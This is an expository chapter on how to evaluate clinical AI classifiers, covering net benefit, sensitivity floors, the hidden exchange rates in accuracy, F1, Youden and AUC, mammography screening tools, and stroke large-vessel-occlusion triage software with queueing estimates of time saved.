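The formula needs an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, and many published rates are the researchers' own judgement. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* uses thresholds from 10% to 40%, because hardly any man would choose a biopsy at a lower risk. Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before having a biopsy. They consider only high-grade cancer, which may explain part of the difference, but neither range came from a survey of patients. Even the consultation for ADNEX left a wide range of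 thresholds, from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations per extra cancer, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5.

Hendrix (2020) measured preferences about artificial intelligence in breast screening more systematically in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*. Ninety-one US primary care doctors and nurse practitioners each answered 15 questions online. Each question offered a choice of two imaginary software products for reading mammograms or a radiologist alone. The products missed 6%, 11% or 15% of cancers and gave false positives to 6%, 11% or 15% of women without cancer. They also differed in four other ways, such as how much a radiologist was involved. Respondents had to give up some advantages to get others, so their choices show how much each one mattered.

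Sensitivity mattered most. In Hendrix's statistical model, cutting missed cancers from 15% to 6% raised a product's appeal by 2.68 units, while the same cut in false positives raised it by 1.68. One percentage point of sensitivity was therefore worth about 1.6 points of specificity. At the breast cancer prevalence Hendrix gives, 6 per 1,000 women, gaining one point of sensitivity finds 0.06 more cancers per 1,000 women, and losing 1.6 points of specificity adds about 16 false alarms. These choices therefore imply accepting about 260 more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

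Respondents differed considerably around this average. Hendrix's analysis sorted them into three groups, and the same arithmetic gives about 390 for the group that put sensitivity first, 150 for the group that mainly wanted radiologists to check every scan, and 230 for the rest.

These figures are unreliable, though. The respondents saw percentages and may not have thought about how many more women have no cancer than have it. Someone who cared equally about a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity would give a figure of about 166 without considering whether 166 false alarms were too many. The sample was also far from random, since only 22 of the 91 respondents answered a mailed invitation and the others came through referrals. Most importantly, the respondents were clinicians, while patients are the ones who go through the extra tests. A better study would tell women how many callbacks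 and cancers to expect per 1,000 screened, and ask them to choose.

### The argument over sensitivity floors

Requiring a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, avoids the difficult task of setting an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues concede that such a minimum looks reasonable but say that it has no basis in decision theory, because the same minimum can require very different decision thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the tool's specificity.

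The stroke example bears this out. Take the average LVO tool, with the same bell-shaped scores as before, and set its threshold so that it finds exactly 90% of LVOs. Its specificity is then about 94% wherever the hospital uses it. But the number of false alarms it takes to find the last few strokes depends heavily on how common LVOs are:

| Share of scans with an LVO | Decision threshold at 90% sensitivity | False alarms per extra stroke at that threshold |
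|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 12.5% | 17% | 5 |
| 5% | 7% | 14 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 71 |

Someone who thinks a missed stroke is as bad as five false alarms at one hospital would not say it is as bad as 71 at another just because the second hospital scans patients more freely.

A sensitivity floor is only a minimum, so it often does no harm. At an LVO prevalence of 12.5%, a hospital willing to accept nine false alarms for each additional LVO found would choose a threshold that finds 93% of LVOs, which already meets a 90% floor. At a prevalence of 1%, however, its best threshold would find only 71%. Raising that to 90% would find 19 more LVOs in 10,000 scans but add about 520 false alarms, or about 27 for each additional LVO, which is three times what the hospital was willing to accept.

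Floors have the advantage of being simple. A regulator or hospital board can write one into a contract before testing starts, and the supplier can't dispute it afterwards by proposing a more flattering exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. It is less clear that floors are easy to audit, because measuring sensitivity requires counting missed cases, which can take years to appear in breast screening. Comparing the net benefit of two tools on the same women requires only the outcomes of the women each tool flagged. Floors also seem to avoid the need to agree on the size of the harms, but a floor implies an exchange rate without stating it. A decision curve shows whether disagreement about that rate would change the choice of tool.

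Hendrix also found that a sensitivity floor did surprisingly well in a test of 28 algorithms from a public competition to read mammograms. The competition's organisers had compared entries by their specificity at a sensitivity of 86%, the level of an average radiologist. Hendrix simulated women's lives under screening every two years and measured the results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. For each algorithm, Hendrix found the threshold that produced the most QALYs and calculated how many would be lost by choosing the threshold in other ways. The 86% floor lost 0.007 QALYs per woman on average, or about two and a half days of healthy life. Decision curve analysis lost 0.053, or about 19 days. In the abstract, Hendrix describes the results of decision curve analysis as not substantially different from the best possible, but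 the detailed results show a statistically significant loss for 24 of the 28 algorithms.

The trouble was probably the exchange rate. Hendrix used 100 false alarms per cancer, after estimating that current practice produces about 109 false positives for every cancer missed. But that ratio compares the total errors of each kind that radiologists make, not how many more false alarms anyone would accept to prevent one more miss. Finding a cancer was worth much more in the simulation. For every 10,000 women, one more percentage point of sensitivity gained at least 8 QALYs, and one more point of specificity gained about 5. At Hendrix's prevalence, this works out to at least roughly 270 false alarms per extra cancer found. Using a rate of 100 therefore led decision curve analysis to thresholds that missed too many cancers by the simulation's standards.

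So the result shows that a sensible sensitivity floor can work better than a carelessly chosen exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, but it doesn't refute decision theory. This floor was sensible because it came from radiologists doing the same job in a similar population. Meeting it still didn't show that an algorithm was fit for use. At 86% sensitivity, the best specificity among the 28 algorithms was 49%, so all of them would have flagged more than half of the women without cancer.

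A hospital that wants to set a minimum sensitivity can first agree on how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. It can then calculate the sensitivity this implies for its own patients and the tool in question, write that figure into the contract, and recalculate it if the prevalence changes.

### Delay, capacity and other things net benefit leaves out

Net benefit counts all true positives as equally beneficial and all false positives as equally harmful. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead when patients differ, using two imagined groups with nearly the same threshold, 10% in one and 11% in the other. In the first group, neither the diagnosis nor a false alarm matters much, while in the second both are matters of life and death. Averaging a tool's net benefit over the two groups weights them equally,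 although nearly all the potential benefit and harm is in the second. Similarly, if one tool guides two treatments, their net benefits are in different units, so adding them requires a judgement about how much more one treatment helps than the other.

Net benefit also leaves out delay, a more serious omission for stroke. If two tools flag the same scans, but one sends its alerts after two minutes and the other after twenty, they have the same net benefit, although the slower alerts may come too late to help. If a hospital would accept more than 80 false alarms per extra stroke detected, flagging every scan has a higher net benefit than using the average LVO tool, even though flagging every scan wouldn't change the order in which they are read. Net benefit works for a triage tool only if every true positive has about the same value, but the minutes an alert saves depend on how long the queue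 is and who else is in it.

Limited capacity causes a different problem, which Van Calster and colleagues mention only in passing. Suppose a breast clinic can assess 30 women for every 1,000 screened, but its exchange rate implies calling back 50. The extra 20 callbacks would create a queue, delaying some women who have cancer. The harm from each false alarm would therefore rise with the number of callbacks, while the formula holds it constant. If the clinic can't expand, it should give its 30 places to the women at highest risk and compare tools by how many cancers they find among those 30.

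Hendrix's simulation counted each false alarm as two weeks of slightly reduced quality of life, equivalent to losing about two days of full health, however many false alarms there were. With the harm per false alarm held constant, calling back every woman after every mammogram was still better than not screening, by 0.063 QALYs per woman, even though no clinic could assess them all.

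## How accuracy, AUC and F1 can mislead

Net benefit requires someone to state an exchange rate. Accuracy, F1 and the Youden index each have a rate built in, but they look more neutral because their formulas don't show it. The built-in rate is rarely one that a doctor or patient would choose. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use.

### Accuracy and calling back nobody

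Accuracy is the share of all people whom a tool or a reader classifies correctly. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 67 of whom have breast cancer. The readers find 50 of the cancers and also call back 149 women who don't have cancer. They classify those 50 women and the remaining 9,784 healthy women correctly, so their accuracy is 98.3%. If the programme called back nobody, it would miss all 67 cancers but classify everyone else correctly, and its accuracy would rise to 99.3%.

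This happens because accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary callback as one error each, which is equivalent to a decision threshold of 50%. By that count, the readers prevented 50 errors by finding cancers and made 149 through unnecessary callbacks. Anyone willing to accept three unnecessary callbacks to find one cancer should prefer the readers.

Accuracy can mislead even when a condition is common, although textbooks usually attribute the problem to rarity. Van Calster and colleagues report that nearly half of the women in the ADNEX ovarian tumour data had cancer, yet recalibrating the model cut its accuracy from 79% to 69% while slightly raising its net benefit. Recalibration added about eight unnecessary extensive operations for each extra cancer detected. Net benefit rose because it weighted one detected cancer as heavily as nine unnecessary operations, while accuracy fell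 because it weights a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally.

### The exchange rates hidden in the Youden index and F1

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a common remedy. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it always ranks tools in the same order as balanced accuracy. The readers score higher on both measures than a policy of calling back nobody, with a balanced accuracy of 87% compared with 50%, and a Youden index of 0.73 compared with zero.

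The Youden index gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity, however many people each represents. In the screening example, one more cancer found is 1/67 of the sensitivity and one more false callback is 1/9,933 of the specificity, so one cancer counts as much as 148 false callbacks. Among the 1,000 angiograms, with 125 strokes and 875 other patients, the rate is seven false alarms per stroke. If the hospital scanned more freely and only 1% of its angiograms showed an LVO, the rate would be 99. It changes with prevalence, even though missing a stroke is just as bad however many healthy people are scanned. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point in terms of thresholds, showing that maximising the Youden index assumes the right decision threshold equals the prevalence.

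A rate chosen this way can still turn out reasonable. Hendrix also used the Youden index to set thresholds for the 28 mammography algorithms. These thresholds lost an average of 0.010 QALYs per woman, or less than four days of healthy life, compared with about 19 days for decision curve analysis. Under its standard definition, the index would imply a rate of about 166 false alarms per cancer at Hendrix's prevalence. That is closer to the rate the simulation implied than the 100 Hendrix chose for decision curve analysis, so the index may have done well by chance.

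F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. In counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The readers' F1 is 100/266, or 0.38, and calling back nobody scores zero. F1's exchange rate between false alarms and cases found is harder to see. F1 is twice the number of cases found, divided by the sum of the number of people flagged and the number who have the condition. Flagging more people therefore raises F1 only if the share of them with the condition is more than half the current F1. For the readers, this threshold is 19%, or about four false callbacks per extra cancer. For a tool with an F1 of 0.1, it is 5%, or 19 false callbacks per extra cancer. As a tool approaches perfection, the rate approaches one false callback per extra cancer. A worse tool can therefore add more false alarms per extra case found and still raise its F1,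 even though missing a cancer is just as serious with a better tool.

F1 also depends on which outcome is labelled positive. Labelling the women without cancer as positive would give the same 10,000 reader decisions an F1 of 0.99.

F1 leaves out the true negatives. The net benefit formula also omits them, but its weight on a false positive comes from comparing unnecessary treatment with leaving a healthy person alone, so the benefit of a true negative is already included. F1 involves no such comparison. The omission matters less where true negatives have no natural count, as when software marks lesions on an image and there is no definite number of places it correctly left unmarked. Van Calster and colleagues expressly make no claim about such tasks.

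The three thresholds for the average LVO tool show how far apart these measures can be:

| Threshold | LVOs missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 175 | 82.2% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Average of the cleared tools | 10 | 75 | 91.5% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Higher | 22 | 26 | 95.2% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Accuracy and F1 are highest at the threshold that misses 22 strokes, and the Youden index is highest at the middle threshold. A hospital that would accept 20 false alarms to find one more stroke should choose the lowest threshold, even though it scores worst on all three measures. The AUC does not help in choosing because it is the same for every threshold.

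### Two tools whose ROC curves cross

Comparing tools by their AUCs is safe if one tool's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere. It can go wrong if the curves cross. Suppose two tools each sort 10,000 women, 100 of them with cancer, into groups with high, middle and low scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, both put the same number of healthy women in each group:

| Score | Women without cancer | Cancers, tool A | Cancers, tool B |
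|---|---|---|---|
| High | 297 | 50 | 70 |
| Middle | 1,683 | 45 | 10 |
| Low | 7,920 | 5 | 20 |

Tool A has an AUC of 0.91 and tool B an AUC of 0.86, counting ties as half. But if the programme calls back only the women with high scores, tool B finds 70 cancers and tool A finds 50, each with 297 false callbacks. Tool A's entire lead in AUC comes from the part of the curve where the programme would call back more than a fifth of healthy women.

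The programme could also call back tool A's middle group and find 95 cancers. Compared with calling back only tool B's high group, that would find 25 more cancers and add 1,683 false callbacks, or about 67 for each extra cancer. Tool B is the better choice for a programme that would accept fewer false callbacks than that per extra cancer, and tool A is better for one that would accept more and has enough clinic capacity to handle them.

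Which tool is better also depends on how the software is used. If the software were used to rule out low-scoring mammograms so that nobody read them, tool A would be clearly better, because it would miss 5 cancers and tool B would miss 20, for the same saving in work.

One possible fix is the partial AUC, which measures only the area within a realistic range. If limited to false-alarm shares of up to 3%, it would rank tool B first. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because a minimum sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision theory. That objection seems weaker when the limit reflects a practical constraint, such as the number of women a clinic can assess, but then it is simpler to count the cancers found at that limit.

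### What the AUC is good for

Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless recommend always reporting the AUC, and they see "no grounds" for calling it misleading. It measures discrimination, or how well a tool separates people with the condition from those without it, and was never meant to weigh the harms of errors. It can also be interpreted simply as a probability.

The AUC also helps to identify what is wrong with a model early in development, before anyone has settled the tool's role or threshold. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, so bad scaling can't be the cause of a poor AUC. Recalibration can correct the scale of the risks but not their order, so a developer with a low AUC needs better predictors or a better model.

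Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors. A supplier who cites an AUC of 0.95 as proof that a tool will help patients is misusing the measure. The AUC may also be lower in new patients, as hospitals found with a sepsis alert that did much worse outside its developer's data.

### Proper measures and the verdict on 32 of them

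Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no set of predicted risks can score better than the correct ones.

Accuracy is usually a poor guide to which model leads to better treatment decisions. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of a disease, and treatment is worth giving when the risk is at least 10%. A model that correctly estimates every patient's risk at 20% flags all 100 and, on average, classifies 20 of them correctly. A model that wrongly estimates every risk at 5% flags nobody and classifies 80 correctly. The second model is four times as accurate, but doctors who followed it would withhold a worthwhile treatment from all 100 patients.

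Van Calster and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, about 30% of whom had the condition, and compared the correct model with ten incorrect ones at a 10% threshold. One incorrect model made the risks too extreme, moving those below 50% towards zero and the rest towards 100%. Its accuracy was 74%, against 41% for the correct model, but its net benefit was 0.096, against 0.231 for the correct model and about 0.227 for treating everyone. A hospital choosing between these two models by accuracy would have picked one far worse than treating everyone, which requires no model.

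A measure is strictly proper if only the correct risks achieve the best expected score. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper. A measure is semi-proper if incorrect risks can tie with the correct ones but can't beat them. The AUC is semi-proper because rescaling the risks doesn't change it, and net benefit is semi-proper because it depends only on which side of the threshold each risk falls.

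Whether a measure is proper can depend on the threshold. Accuracy is semi-proper at a threshold of 50%, and the Youden index and balanced accuracy are semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence, because their hidden exchange rates imply those thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues also class F1 as semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. The algebra above instead gives a threshold of half the best achievable F1, but the two thresholds are nearly the same in their simulation, at 0.28 and 0.30.

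The review's second criterion is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the harms of errors, without mixing the two. In the review's published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 of the 32 measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

| Measures (number) | Proper or semi-proper | Clear focus | Advice |
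|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (1) | Yes | Yes | Report |
| Calibration measures (6) | Yes | Yes | Show a calibration plot; the numbers are optional |
| Brier score and similar overall measures (7) | Yes | Yes | Optional, handy for comparing models |
| Net benefit, its standardised form, expected cost (3) | Yes | Yes | Report, with a curve over reasonable thresholds |
| Precision-recall area, partial AUC (2) | Yes | No | Avoid |
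| Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index and three others (6) | No | Yes | Avoid |
| Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, negative predictive value (4) | No | Yes | Optional, in pairs |
| Two measures based on average predicted risks (2) | No | Yes | Avoid |
| F1 (1) | No | No | Avoid |

They also recommend a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for people with and without the condition.

The first criterion is mathematical, but the second involves more judgement. Accuracy passes the second, for instance, even though counting a false positive and a false negative as equally bad mixes statistics and values as much as anything in F1 does. This makes little practical difference, since the advice is to avoid both measures.

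The advice to report sensitivity and specificity together matters more for stroke triage and breast screening. A tool can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everyone, or perfect specificity by flagging nobody. A stroke tool's sensitivity therefore means little without its specificity at the same threshold, and a screening tool's specificity means little without its sensitivity. None of the 32 measures covers speed, so a stroke team would have to measure time saved separately.

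### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many machine-learning researchers think that the AUC is unsuitable for rare conditions. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason. The ROC curve plots false alarms as a share of the people without the condition, so when that group is very large, many false alarms can look like a small share. Tool B's 297 false callbacks, for example, are only 3% of the healthy women, but they outnumber the cancers it finds by more than four to one.

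The usual alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. The area under it summarises the curve, as the AUC does for the ROC curve. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier to support preferring this area. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes selecting a classifier by this area because many abnormalities are rare.

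*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given set of patients, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve differ in how they weight false positives. For each person with the condition, the AUC uses the share of healthy people who score higher. The precision-recall area divides that share by the proportion of all people, sick or healthy, who score higher. That proportion is tiny among the highest scores, so mistakes there count for much more.

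The area under the precision-recall curve gives much more weight to ranking mistakes at the top of the list than to those further down, while the AUC weights them equally. Suppose a tool ranks the 1,000 angiograms, 125 of which show an LVO, and puts a scan without an LVO just above one with an LVO. Swapping the two corrects the order of one of the 109,375 pairs of scans with and without an LVO, so the AUC rises by the same amount wherever they were in the list. If they were in the top two places, the swap adds 0.004 to the precision-recall area, using the standard approximation. If they were in places 500 and 501, and the lower scan was the last of the 125 strokes and so the one the tool is most likely to miss, the swap adds about a thousandth as much.

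McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on how the tool will be used, not on how rare the condition is. The precision-recall area emphasises mistakes at the top of the ranked list, which is appropriate when false alarms do more harm than missed cases. When missed cases do more harm, mistakes further down the list matter more, so that emphasis is wrong. If nobody yet knows how people will use a model, there is no reason to fix one mistake before another, which favours the AUC.

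Tools A and B show this. A has the higher AUC, but its area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.09, compared with about 0.14 for B. Cancer is equally rare in both programmes, yet B is the better choice for a programme that calls back only the highest scores, and A is better for one that rules out the lowest.

The emphasis on high scores can also be unfair. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of patients with prevalences of 5% and 1%. They repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept whichever of 15 candidates scored best. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by precision-recall area improved it in the higher-prevalence group and made it worse in the other. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences, but showed the same bias where the prevalences were further apart. A breast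 screening developer who selected models by precision-recall area might therefore neglect groups of women in whom cancer is less common.

Van Calster and colleagues add that the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation and changes with the prevalence. A tool that guesses at random has an area equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.14 is poor if half the patients are ill but far better than chance if 1% are.

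The critics have the stronger argument, but the people they criticise are right that a small false-alarm share can still mean a large number of false alarms. A hospital can address this by reporting the PPV, or the false alarms per case found, at its own threshold and prevalence, without averaging over every other threshold.

### Whether the choice of measure changes which tool wins

These problems matter little in practice when every measure ranks the tools in the same order. In Hendrix's comparison, the 28 mammography algorithms ranked in effectively the same order by AUC, by specificity at 86% sensitivity, and by the maximum QALYs each could produce in the simulation. Hendrix's explanation is that a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity were worth similar amounts of health, so using a measure that ignores the difference between them did little harm.

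Two features of the comparison made agreement likely. The algorithms' AUCs ranged from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.87, and almost any measure can distinguish tools that differ so much. Hendrix also used the best threshold for each algorithm, so none could rank lower because of a badly chosen threshold. The agreement also depended on the harms assumed. When Hendrix counted each false alarm as three or six times as harmful, the best six algorithms remained the best six, but the order of the rest changed almost completely. A buyer might have been safe using the AUC to choose among the leading products, but not among the middling ones.

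Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023), in *Applicability Area*, found a much sharper disagreement, in which the best of 40 models by their measure ranked 23rd by AUC. They trained the models on a dataset about diabetes in Pima women, using five methods and eight settings for the relative weight of the two kinds of error. To calculate their measure, they find the range of prevalences at which using a model is better than treating everyone or treating nobody, for each cutoff on the model's scores, and add up these ranges over all cutoffs. At an exchange rate of nine, for example, the average LVO tool at its usual cutoff would be worth using wherever between about 1% and a little over half of scans showed an LVO.

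This striking result doesn't show that the model with the highest AUC was the wrong choice. The new measure also averages over cutoffs and prevalences that a given clinic may never see, and it counts a tiny gain as much as a large one. A rank of 23rd may also reflect a very small difference in AUC, since many of the 40 models were variations on the same method. To find out which model was better for a particular clinic, someone would have to compare their net benefit at that clinic's prevalence and threshold.

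*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a real purchasing decision. Kim and colleagues compared two FDA-cleared mammography tools, which they did not name, on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first tool had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. The researchers then asked how much of the reading each tool could safely take over. Their method, SA-ROC, starts with the lowest PPV a hospital would accept for acting on a high score without human review, and the lowest negative predictive value it would accept for dismissing a low one. It then finds the two cutoffs that meet these targets and leaves mammograms that score between them to a radiologist.

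At the strictest setting, which allowed no missed cancers among the dismissed mammograms, the tool with the lower AUC could dismiss 290 of the 1,000, but the one with the higher AUC could dismiss only 167. With targets below 95%, the tool with the higher AUC left less for radiologists to read. Kim and colleagues also simulated two tools with the same AUC of 0.960. At the strictest setting, one left a far larger zone of uncertainty than the other because its scores for sick and healthy people overlapped more.

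So the AUC did not identify the better tool for ruling out mammograms with near certainty, the riskiest role software can have. The result may not hold elsewhere. When a tool must not miss any cancers, the lowest-scoring cancer sets the cutoff, so one unusual mammogram among the 400 could have decided the comparison. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such cutoffs rest on very few cases and may be unstable. They also set and judged the cutoffs on the same mammograms. Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, missing none of 400 cancers would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.75%.

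The looser targets would not transfer to ordinary screening. When 40% of the mammograms show cancer, a tool has to detect cancer better than chance to reach a negative predictive value of 95%, but in ordinary screening even discarding mammograms at random would give a higher value. To use either tool in this way, a programme would have to fix the cutoff on one set of mammograms and then count the missed cancers in another, much larger set with a realistic share of healthy women.

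## Measuring a stroke triage tool: detection and minutes saved

A stroke triage tool can save time only for patients whose scans it flags, so an evaluation should start with sensitivity. It should then use sensitivity to estimate the minutes saved, which also depend on the tool's false alarms, how busy the radiologists are, and what they do when a flagged scan arrives.

### Sensitivity for which clots?

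*Real World Experience With Viz.AI Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection* cites Viz.ai's reported sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 93.8% for its tool, the first of this kind that the FDA authorised. That is slightly better than the average of the 12 cleared tools in the earlier example. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of four commercial products, gives sensitivities typically between 78% and 97% and specificities between 74% and 97% for clots in the largest arteries. Some of these figures come from independent studies and others from vendor-initiated ones. In a direct comparison on 50 patients, Aidoc's tool detected 78% of LVOs and RapidAI's detected 74%. Fifty patients are too few to show which is better, but both figures are well below the 96.3% that Viz.ai reports for its own product.

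Much of this variation comes from where the clots are. The internal carotid artery carries blood up the neck and into the front of the brain. Its largest branch is the middle cerebral artery, whose first stretch is called M1. M1 divides into M2 branches, which lead to M3 branches, and the vessels get narrower at each step. Researchers agree that a clot in the internal carotid or M1 is an LVO, but they disagree about M2. Many use the term "medium-vessel occlusion" for clots in M2 and beyond.

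Yesil (2026), in *AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions*, summarises a meta-analysis from the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that pooled 31 reports on 15,708 patients:

| Location of the clot | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Carotid or M1 | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| M2 or M3 | 52.7% | 94.8% |
| LVOs as a whole | 80.1% | 91.9% |

The difference between locations remained after the analysts adjusted for CT slice thickness, study design and algorithm type. A single sensitivity figure therefore depends on the mix of clots in the study, and a supplier could raise it by leaving out the M2 clots. Using the pooled figures, a tool would have a sensitivity of 84% in a study where a fifth of the clots were in M2 or M3, and 72% in one where half of them were.

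The estimate for M2 and M3 is uncertain because the meta-analysis rates the certainty of that evidence as very low, and at least one newer tool does better. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested an Aidoc product designed to find both large- and medium-vessel clots, using 3,031 emergency CT angiograms from ten hospitals in one region. The software found 64 of 69 large-vessel occlusions (93%) and 121 of 159 medium-vessel ones (76%). Radiologists found 87% and 79% in their ordinary reports, and neither difference was statistically significant. Medium-vessel clots are hard for radiologists too, so a tool that misses about a quarter of them may be no worse than the doctor who reads the scan.

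A negative result still does little to rule out these clots. With the pooled figures, if a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of a clot in M2 or M3 and the tool doesn't flag one, the chance falls only to about 18%.

The back of the brain has its own arteries, and some tools don't cover them. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) found only one study that tested software on clots there. The software's sensitivity was zero, but the confidence interval extended to 20%, which suggests that the study included few such patients. Sensitivity also depends on where in the carotid a clot is. It was between 84% and 100% for clots at the top, where the artery forks, but the study of clots at the back of the brain also found very low sensitivity for another type of carotid clot.

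How much a missed clot matters depends on whether doctors would have removed it, which is less settled for clots in the narrower arteries. *Rethinking Endovascular Therapy for Distal Medium Vessel Occlusions After DISTALS* (Shoirah, 2026) discusses a trial of a thrombectomy device in patients with such clots. A hospital should want a tool that finds these clots if removing them helps, but otherwise alerts about them mostly add work. Either way, the hospital needs a separate sensitivity for each location, so that it can count only the clots it would treat.

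### Scans and clots that the figure leaves out

Andersson and colleagues report an overall sensitivity of 82% (178 of 218 occlusions). Their study is unusually careful, and detailed enough to show what information can be missing from even a good sensitivity figure.

First, the software gave no valid output for 227 of the 3,031 scans (7.5%). The hospital gets no alert for these patients, so in practice the software misses any clots they have. If clots were as common in these scans as in the rest (8%), it missed about 18 this way. There could have been more, because very ill patients may find it harder to lie still for a good scan.

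The study also left six occlusions out of its sensitivity figure because they were outside the product's intended use. Soun and colleagues did the same with clots that RAPID LVO was not approved to find.

Finally, nobody reread the scans that both the software and the radiologist had passed as clear, so the study could not count the occlusions that both missed. Their number can be estimated from the 218 known occlusions, of which the software found 178 and the radiologists 177. If at least one of them found each known occlusion, both found 137, only the software found 41 and only the radiologists found 40. If they also missed occlusions independently of each other, both missed about 41 × 40/137, or 12. The real number is probably higher, because an occlusion that is hard for a radiologist to see is likely to be hard for software to detect as well.

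| Occlusions counted | Number | Share the software flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Within the intended use, with a valid output | 218 | 82% |
| Plus 6 outside the intended use | 224 | 79% |
| Plus about 18 in scans with no valid output | 242 | 74% |
| Plus about 12 that both missed | 254 | 70% |

The last three rows assume that the software flagged none of the added clots. These rough estimates suggest that sensitivity in a hospital could be about 12 percentage points below the published figure, even if the study contained no errors. A buyer should ask how many scans the software failed to process and count any clots in them as misses.

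### False alarms and the stroke team

The same study's results on false alarms were much more encouraging. The Aidoc product raised 11 false alarms among 2,580 scans without an occlusion, a specificity of 99.6%. It would have raised about 220 at the average specificity of the 12 cleared tools, and between about 80 and 670 at the specificities of 74% to 97% in the review of four commercial products.

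For a stroke specialist, these are very different tools. If each also raised the 178 true alerts, 94% of the alerts would be real with 11 false alarms, fewer than half with 220, and only about one in five with 670. The scans came from about five months, so 220 false alarms would be roughly three every two days across the ten hospitals. Opening the images for each alert takes a few minutes, which isn't much work in total, but some of the alerts would come in the middle of the night.

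False alarms make up a larger share of alerts where LVOs are rarer. In this region, LVOs appeared in 2.5% of the scans that the software processed. At that prevalence, about 22% of the alerts from an average cleared tool would be real, compared with 61% in the earlier example. *Impact of pre-test probability on AI LVO detection* (2025) sorts published groups of patients by how doctors selected them, because selection largely determines how common LVOs are. A hospital should therefore ask how many false alarms per week to expect from its own scans, and who will receive them.

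### From sensitivity to minutes

For tools that reorder the radiologist's reading list, researchers at the FDA have worked out how sensitivity and specificity translate into time. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, treat scans as customers in a queue and radiologists as the people serving them. The tool lets flagged scans jump the queue, so the mean wait of stroke patients is

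mean wait with the tool = Se × W(flagged) + (1 − Se) × W(unflagged),

where Se is the sensitivity and W is the average wait before a radiologist reads the scan. Time saved is the difference between this and the mean wait without the tool. Since the formula includes the strokes that the tool missed, a supplier can't improve the result by reporting only the successes.

The simplest case has one radiologist, who is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes on average to read a scan. One scan in ten shows a stroke. The tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages that Thompson and colleagues found for 82 cleared triage devices of all kinds. When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist puts aside any unflagged scan and returns to it later. Scans arrive at random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in queueing theory.

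Without the tool, the average wait is the reading time multiplied by the busy share and divided by the idle share:

10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 minutes.

With the tool, the share of scans that it flags is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.194.

Flagged scans never wait for unflagged ones, so it is as if they had a radiologist of their own, who is busy only 0.8 × 0.194, or 15.5%, of the time. Their average wait is therefore

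10 × 0.155/0.845 = 1.8 minutes.

Unflagged scans wait for everything ahead of them and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. Their average wait, including interruptions, is

10/(0.845 × 0.2) − 10 = 49 minutes.

The mean wait for all strokes is 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49, or 4.2 minutes, so the tool saves about 36 minutes per stroke patient. Thompson and colleagues write that it saves "about an hour" in a clinic this busy, but that can't be right, because the whole wait without the tool is only 40 minutes. The caption to their summary plot gives roughly 36 minutes.

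The tool misses 5% of strokes, but the patients it misses account for more than half of the time that stroke patients spend waiting. Each of them waits about 9 minutes longer than they would have without the tool.

Changing the two error rates shows how much each one matters:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Mean wait, all strokes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
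| 95% | 89% | 1.8 min | 49 min | 4.2 min | 36 min |
| 95% | 60% | 5.7 min | 69 min | 8.9 min | 31 min |
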